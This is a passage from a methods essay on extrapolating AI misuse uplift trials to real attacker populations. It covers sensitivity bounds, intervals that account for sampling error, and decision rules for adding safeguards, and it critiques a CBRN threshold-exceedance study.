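Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, limit how much the makeup of the trial and target populations can differ. Their sensitivity parameter Γ is a ratio, unlike the Γ of the previous section. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, any combination of unrecorded effect modifiers must be between 1/Γ and Γ times as common in the target population as in the trial. If Γ is 1.5, a combination found in 30% of volunteers must occur in between 20% and 45% of comparable attackers. Equivalently, knowing someone's unrecorded characteristics can change the odds that they are an attacker rather than a volunteer by a factor of at most 1.5.

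The analyst gives each volunteer a weight between 1/Γ and Γ, in addition to the usual weight for recorded characteristics, and finds the weights that give the highest and lowest uplift. This is a linear programme, like the search over attacker shares described earlier. Without further constraints, the weights can describe an impossible population. If Γ is 1.5, for example, multiplying every success in the AI arm by 1.5 would give a cell culture success rate of 103%.

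Nie and colleagues therefore require the weighted average of the volunteers' recorded characteristics in each arm to match the target population's average. In the single-type example, this requires only that the weights average one, which narrows the range from between −37 and +66 points to between −17 and +42.

| Γ | Cell culture uplift | Cell culture uplift if AI never hurts | Core sequence uplift |
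|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 to 21 points | 12 to 15 points | −3 to 0 points |
| 1.2 | 0 to 28 points | 11 to 16 points | −4 to +1 points |
| 1.5 | −17 to +42 points | 9 to 20 points | −6 to +3 points |
| 2 | −40 to +57 points | 7 to 27 points | −11 to +7 points |

A missing characteristic only 1.2 times as common in one population as in the other could be enough to remove the cell culture uplift. But the extreme populations behind these figures contain many people whom AI causes to fail. If no kind of person is worse off with AI on average, reweighting can multiply or divide the average uplift by no more than Γ, so the range is 13.6 / Γ to 13.6 × Γ. The conclusion of a developer with a 5-point threshold would then hold for Γ up to 2.7. Even without that assumption, the core sequence uplift stays below 5 points until Γ reaches about 1.7.

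Nie and colleagues checked the method on a Californian welfare-to-work programme that several counties had tested in separate trials. They used the Los Angeles results to predict the programme's effect on incomes in Riverside, and vice versa, then compared each prediction with the county's own trial. As they increased Γ, the ranges came to include the actual results, and matching on recorded characteristics made the ranges meaningfully narrower. When the method is applied to attackers, that matching relies on the assumed attacker distribution, so the narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption.

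A finite Γ also rules out the situation in the earlier examples, where all attackers share a trait that some volunteers lack. Those volunteers would need a weight of zero, which is below 1/Γ for every finite Γ. For example, if every attacker is willing to work in secret for a year, some volunteers are not, and this willingness affects uplift, then no finite Γ is large enough.

### What each method asks an expert to judge

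| Method | Question for the expert | Example answer | Cell culture uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | None | None | −100 to +100 points |
| AI never hurts | Could AI make any kind of attacker less likely to succeed? | No | 0 to 100 points |
| Shared trait | What share of volunteers have everything that sets attackers apart? | At least 80% | −8 to +42 points |
| Bias functions | How many points more or less than similar volunteers do attackers gain? | At most 10 | 4 to 24 points |
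| Changed odds | How much higher or lower are attackers' odds of success in each arm? | At most a factor of 1.5 | −5 to +32 points |
| Selection limits | How much more or less common among attackers is any missing characteristic? | At most a factor of 1.5 | −17 to +42 points |

The methods cannot be ranked by the widths of these ranges, because the example answers are not equally cautious. The same factor of 1.5 allows a wider range when it limits selection than when it limits the odds of success, so two experts who both answer "1.5" may disagree.

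The question about selection is the hardest to answer because it covers every missing characteristic, including those the expert has never considered. A single characteristic that all attackers share would make any finite answer wrong. The share of volunteers with a characteristic is easier to investigate, but the resulting range is often too wide to use.

Bias functions are the most direct way to elicit what a decision requires, which is how much more or less attackers gain than similar volunteers do. But an expert can give that number without having any reason for it. Asking about each arm separately makes experts show their reasoning. An expert who expects attackers to gain 10 points less than volunteers then has to explain why whatever makes attackers different would hold them back more with a chatbot than with a search engine.

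## Combining the uncertainties and reaching a decision

Most of the ranges so far leave out sampling error in the trial's estimates. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards needs an interval that also accounts for this error, and a rule for choosing when the interval spans the threshold.

### Adding sampling error to a range

In the Active Site trial, sampling error adds more uncertainty than the assumption about how many attackers persist. The cell culture uplift of 13.6 points has a 95% interval of about −2 to 28. Assuming that half of attackers persist, instead of 84%, lowered the estimate by 6 points, from 14 to 8. The trial would have needed about 950 volunteers, instead of 153, to reduce its margin of error to 6 points.

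Suppose experts agree that unmeasured persistence shifts the estimate by at most 6 points in either direction. If the trial's estimate had no sampling error, the attackers' uplift would be between 7.6 and 19.6 points. Adding the full sampling margin of 15 points at each end gives an interval of −7 to 35, which has a 95% chance of containing the whole range that an estimate without sampling error would give.

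Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that this is wider than necessary if the aim is to contain the true uplift, which is a single number somewhere in the range. If the true value is near the top, the interval will miss it only if the estimated top is much too low. An error large enough to put the estimated bottom above it is very unlikely. The analyst therefore has to guard against error mainly at one end, without knowing which. Their interval extends C standard errors beyond each end of the range, where C solves

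**Φ(C + width of range / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95**

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the width is zero, C is 1.96, as in an ordinary confidence interval. As the range widens, C falls towards 1.645. Here the range is 12 points wide and the standard error is 7.6, so C is 1.65 and the interval is −5 to 32.

*Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) calls this interval a standard tool, but it is not always the right one. Molinari reports an argument that policymakers who want robust decisions may prefer an interval that covers the whole range. This argument applies to a developer who intends to act on the top of the range, regardless of where the true uplift lies.

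The method also needs care when the width of the range is estimated from data. *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) showed that Imbens and Manski's general result depends on an unstated assumption about how precisely the width can be estimated. This causes no difficulty in the persistence example because the experts fixed the width at 12 points. But in the invented trial with 200 volunteers, the range runs from 5 points if no attackers hold a science degree to 17.5 if half do. Both ends are estimates, so the width is too. The standard error is 8.3 points at the lower end, because it rests on only 40 people, and 5.5 points at the upper end.

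For such cases, *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) proposes going 1.64 standard errors beyond each end, then adding any values in an ordinary 95% interval around a weighted average of the two ends. This works unless the estimates of the two ends are very strongly correlated. For the invented trial, the resulting interval is −9 to 27 points. With 20,000 volunteers it would be 3.6 to 18.4 points, and nearly all the remaining width would come from not knowing how many attackers hold degrees.

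Tipping points should allow for sampling error too. *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs* (2025), an economics paper, calculates how badly an assumption must fail before the Imbens–Manski interval includes zero. The same calculation works with a decision threshold in place of zero. In the invented trial, the transported estimate was 10 points and the developer's threshold was 15, so ignoring sampling error, an error of 5 points would change the conclusion. With 20,000 volunteers, an error limit of 3.9 points is enough for the interval to reach 15. With 200, the interval includes 15 even if the assumption holds.

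### Averaging over attacker distributions

Instead of reporting a range, an analyst can treat the shares and the uplifts as uncertain quantities, assign probabilities to their possible values and calculate the expected uplift. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

**E[Σₖ qₖτₖ] = Σₖ E[qₖτₖ] = Σₖ (E[qₖ]E[τₖ] + Cov(qₖ, τₖ)).**

The second step is the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to be high or low together. If the shares are independent of the uplifts, every covariance is zero, leaving

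**expected uplift = Σₖ E[qₖ]E[τₖ].**

Expected absolute uplift then depends only on the mean share and mean uplift of each type. The experts' uncertainty about the shares does not affect it, and neither does correlation between the shares of different types.

This shortcut fails for relative uplift and for the chance of crossing a threshold. Suppose the three attacker populations based on Righetti's scenario are equally likely. Their absolute uplifts are 1.7, 3.3 and 5.5 points. The table compares the average of the three populations' results with the result for a single population that has the average of their shares.

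| Quantity | Average over the three populations | Result at the average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute uplift | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Relative uplift | 6.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Chance that uplift exceeds 5 points | One in three | Zero |

The average ratio is high because hardly anyone in one population succeeds without AI, which makes that population's ratio 9.9. The figure of 3.6 is a better guide to expected harm because it is the ratio of expected success rates. To estimate the chance that uplift crosses 5 points, an analyst needs the whole distribution of shares. If the experts all agreed on the average shares, expected uplift would be the same, but they would put that chance at zero.

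Mean shares also differ from the shares at central attempt rates. At Righetti's central rate of 0.3 attempts per million, PhDs make up 1.7% of attackers. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.03, 0.3 or 3 per million, their mean share is 5.5%, because the highest rate raises the share far more than the lowest reduces it. Expected uplift is then 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 at the central rate.

#### Correlated judgements

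The covariance matters when the same belief affects both the shares and the uplifts. Suppose two experts disagree about PhDs. One thinks they make up 15% of attackers and gain 40 points from AI, and the other thinks they make up 1% and gain nothing. Averaging the shares and gains separately gives 8% and 20 points, so PhDs contribute 1.6 points to average uplift. But the first expert's beliefs imply a contribution of 6 points and the second's imply zero, for an average of 3. If the expert with the higher share had given the lower gain, the average would be 0.2.

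The number of attempts and the chance of success are plausibly positively correlated, since people who expect AI to help them succeed have more reason to attempt an attack. Analysts should therefore calculate the uplift from each expert's complete set of answers before averaging. A simulation that draws every input separately sets the covariance to zero, even if the experts believe the inputs are correlated.

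### The argument over averaging

The main objection to averaging is that it requires some probabilities that a trial provides no evidence about. Data on volunteers can correct a mistaken belief about their uplift, but not about the share of attackers with a PhD. Even in a very large trial, the interval around the average would reflect the analyst's prior beliefs about the shares. Molinari describes a result that such intervals end up inside the range consistent with the data and assumptions, which makes them too narrow by the usual standard for confidence intervals.

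In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises the habit of reporting exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, which he calls "incredible certitude". One form is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts make contradictory predictions because they started from different assumptions. For example, two developers might each report a single uplift figure based on different attacker distributions. Manski argues that weaker assumptions attract wider agreement, and that scientists who want to be trusted should admit what they don't know.

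However, a range discards information that experts have. Someone who considers a 15% share of PhDs possible but very unlikely can only include it in the range or leave it out. Molinari describes a compromise from Bayesian statistics, which uses a single probability distribution for quantities the data can inform and a set of distributions for the rest. For uplift, this means averaging over the sampling error in each attacker type's uplift and reporting a range across beliefs about attackers. If shares and uplifts are independent, the analyst needs only the mean shares from each expert.

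### Three rules for one range

Suppose uplift is between 2.0 and 7.4 points, as it was under the illustrative limits on the three attacker types, with a central estimate of 3.3. Safeguards would remove all of the uplift, but the developer considers their drawbacks as bad as 5 points of uplift. The safeguards are worth adding only if uplift exceeds 5 points.

| Decision | Loss if uplift is 2.0 | Loss if uplift is 3.3 | Loss if uplift is 7.4 | Largest regret |
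|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Do not add them | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 2.4 |

A developer following the worst-case rule, known as maximin, adds safeguards because the largest loss is 5.0 with them and 7.4 without. A developer who minimises expected loss does not add them, whether they take the expected uplift to be 3.3 or 3.9.

Regret is the difference between the loss from a decision and the loss from the best decision in hindsight. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a policymaker might have to pay in compensation for a wrong decision. Adding safeguards leads to a regret of 3.0 points if uplift turns out to be 2.0, and leaving them out leads to a regret of 2.4 points if it turns out to be 7.4. A developer using minimax regret picks the decision with the smaller maximum regret, and so does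 not add safeguards.

For any range from L to H and any threshold c, the rules reduce to simple comparisons:

- worst case: add safeguards if H is above c;
- expected value: add them if the mean is above c;
- minimax regret: add them if the midpoint, (L + H)/2, is above c.

The midpoint here is 4.7, close enough to 5 that small changes to the limits can change the decision. If the experts raised the ceiling on PhDs from 15% to a little over 18%, or the floor on STEM bachelors from 10% to 17%, a developer using minimax regret would add safeguards. The central estimate would stay at 3.3 in both cases.

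#### Partial safeguards

A developer may be able to apply safeguards to only some users. If the safeguards cover a fraction f of use, and their costs and benefits are both proportional to f, the largest regret is 3.0f if uplift is low and 2.4(1 − f) if it is high. These are equal when f is 44%, which reduces the largest regret to 1.3 points. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the smallest achievable maximum regret is the product of the two regrets (here 3.0 and 2.4) divided by their sum.

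In that paper, the fraction is the probability of choosing one of two actions at random. Using it as the share of users covered by safeguards is more attractive than deciding at random whether to release a model, but it assumes that the harm prevented is proportional to the share of users covered, which is doubtful. If attackers can move to accounts without safeguards, covering 44% of users could prevent much less than 44% of the harm. A staged release, in which only vetted users get full access at first, would fit the assumption better if the vetting worked.

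### Which rule to use

Expected value is the natural choice for someone who trusts the probabilities. It accounts for every outcome, and over many separate decisions it gives the lowest average loss. But mistakes about the attacker distribution will not average out over many releases. A developer who underestimates the share of attackers who are trained biologists will make the same error for every model, so the losses will accumulate.

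The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, and it is most appealing when the harm is irreversible and falls on people who had no say in the decision. The usual objection is that a developer following it would restrict every model, whatever its trial found, because uplift could be as high as 100 points if nothing is assumed about attackers. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that, in a general class of problems, ignoring all the data is optimal under this rule. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that the rule is "unreasonably pessimistic".

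However, the worst case can be small if the developer has reasons to rule out some possibilities. If experts agreed that PhDs made up at most 5% of attackers and people with STEM bachelor's degrees at most 30%, the highest uplift would be 4.6 points, and a developer following the worst-case rule would not add safeguards. Similarly, assuming that attackers succeed no more often than volunteers kept the worst-case estimate of core sequence uplift in the Active Site trial below a 15-point threshold.

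The rule does make the experts' least plausible scenario decisive, so the objection is correct on that point. Opocher notes that worst cases in the theoretical literature often involve distributions that are implausible in practice, and suggests recalculating the worst case using only the distributions that are still possible once the data are collected. A trial cannot narrow the range of attacker shares in this way, but records of past attackers might rule out some of the extremes.

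The worst-case rule also looks less cautious if the harm from safeguards is uncertain. If safeguards that block biology questions might delay a vaccine, the worst outcome with them could be worse than the worst outcome without them.

Minimax regret gives weight to both kinds of mistake and needs no probabilities. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) applies a version of it when the trial population differs from the target population, squaring the regret so that large mistakes count for more. The weakness of minimax regret is that it depends on the two ends of the range, which experts are usually least sure of. An expert who raises the ceiling on the share of PhDs by three or four percentage points "to be safe" could change the decision.

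Minimax regret seems the most reasonable of the three rules for a developer who can defend limits on the attacker shares but not probabilities within those limits, provided the possible losses are ordinary. The worst-case rule is easier to justify if crossing the threshold would be catastrophic. The rules disagree in the example, which shows that the choice depends on attitudes to risk as well as on evidence.

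### Amazon's threshold study

Developers can also use a statistical test as the decision rule. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of the largest uplift studies so far. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights recruited 527 participants (the group sizes in the paper add up to 531) to write, but not carry out, plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which had involved AI.

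One group planned without the AI model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Another planned without it and stopped after the first day, and a third used it from the start. The researchers could compare plans written with and without AI ("generative uplift"), and plans before and after revision with AI ("revisionist uplift").

A domain showed material uplift only if at least one metric passed two tests in both comparisons. The difference had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of metrics grows, and it had to be at least 10% of the metric's range. Gupta and colleagues report that only the radiological domain met this standard, although their discussion of that result mentions only generative uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

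Setting the criteria in advance prevented the researchers from choosing a standard that suited the results. But the rule assumes that the model gives no material uplift unless the study shows otherwise. Manski describes the same practice in medicine, where doctors keep the existing treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different. In a misuse study, this default favours release when the study is small or noisy, because such a study is less likely to detect uplift.

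Suppose a domain has 20 metrics, scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, and AI truly adds 10 points to one metric. With 45 people using AI and 92 without it, as in the chemical domain, a rough calculation gives that metric about a 39% chance of passing the generative comparison, and it would then also have to pass the revisionist one. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the gain is below 10 points.

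Requiring both kinds of uplift is also hard to justify, because attackers can use a model in whichever way helps them most. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist results were significant in opposite directions. In addition, nobody spent a second day revising their plans without AI, so some of any improvement in the revisionist comparison could have come from the extra four hours of work.

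#### Would the verdict hold for other attackers?

The participants came from a narrow range of backgrounds. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, they needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not hold a relevant degree. For the nuclear domain, they needed no relevant courses and could have taken at most two. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete novices because novices could not act on the model's guidance, and more skilled people because they are already capable.

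They add that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect. In a randomised comparison this would not happen automatically, because skilled people would raise the scores in both groups. Average uplift would increase only if AI helped them more than it helped the others, and that increase would be real. Their better argument is that many safety policies focus on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. That is a legitimate question, but focusing on it means choosing an attacker distribution that gives no weight to anyone outside the chosen range.

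Readers cannot use the published results to test the verdict under a different attacker distribution. The researchers recorded participants' degree status, coursework and previous use of language models, and tried to balance the groups on previous use. But the paper reports results only by domain and metric, not by background. Amazon could reweight the results within the range of people it recruited, though that range included no trained chemists or biologists.

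A reader can calculate what gain among attackers outside the participants' range would bring the overall average to the 10-point standard, using the same weighted average as for any attacker type that a trial left out. For example, if participants gained 4 points on a 100-point metric and a quarter of attackers were outside the range, those attackers would have to gain 28 points to bring the average to 10. If participants gained 12 points, the average would fall to 10 if a fifth of attackers were outside the range and gained only 2. These figures are invented, but anyone with the study's figures could do the same calculation. It addresses only the size requirement, because the significance test applies to the sample of participants and reweighting can't extend it to attackers.

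Another criterion in the study is whether experts' ratings of AI-assisted plans exceed the rate at which past plots got as far as using a weapon. For radiological plots that rate was 3 in 42, or 7%, and the participants' plans averaged 23%. This comparison doesn't measure uplift. It leaves out the plans written without AI, so the criterion could be met even if the model had no effect. A rating of a student's plan is also very different from the record of a real plot.

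### What a report should state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusions, whether they registered those conditions in advance, and any notable disagreements over interpretation. Its checklist is for automated benchmarks, but the same requirements suit uplift trials. A checklist for claims about attackers needs further entries, shown here for the three-type example.

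| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Threshold and decision rule | 5 points, with the rule chosen before the results |
| Set of attacker distributions | PhDs 1–15%, STEM bachelors 10–40%, everyone else the remainder; each expert's answers listed |
| Source of each type's uplift | Assumed for all three types, measured for none |
| Range and central estimate | 2.0 to 7.4 points; 3.3 |
| Tipping point, expected value | A mean PhD share of about 12%, with the other types in their present proportions |
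| Tipping point, minimax regret | A PhD ceiling of about 18% instead of 15% |
| Tipping point, worst case | A PhD ceiling of about 2.4% |
| Sensitivity parameters | Moderation strength and imbalance; if their product is 1.7 points, the central estimate reaches 5 |

A report based on a trial should give a combined interval that includes sampling error, and show separately how much of the interval's width comes from the assumptions. Readers can then tell whether recruiting more volunteers would narrow it much.

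The report should also give an example of the sensitivity parameters. A product of 1.7 points could mean that a characteristic adds 17 points to uplift and is ten percentage points more common among attackers than among comparable volunteers.

Researchers should also publish the number of successes and failures in each arm for every combination of recorded characteristics, not only for one characteristic at a time. Someone who wants to try a different attacker distribution needs those counts. *Partial Identification of Personalized Treatment Response with Trial-reported Analyses of Binary Subgroups* (2022), which builds bounds from published medical subgroup results, finds that existing methods for confidence sets cannot be applied to those bounds, because the separate subgroup figures do not show how their sampling errors are related.

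Readers might be able to identify individual volunteers in small groups, and some evidence about attackers may be classified. STREAM proposes giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement alongside the results. The same body could rerun the calculation with its own attacker distribution and report whether the conclusion changed.
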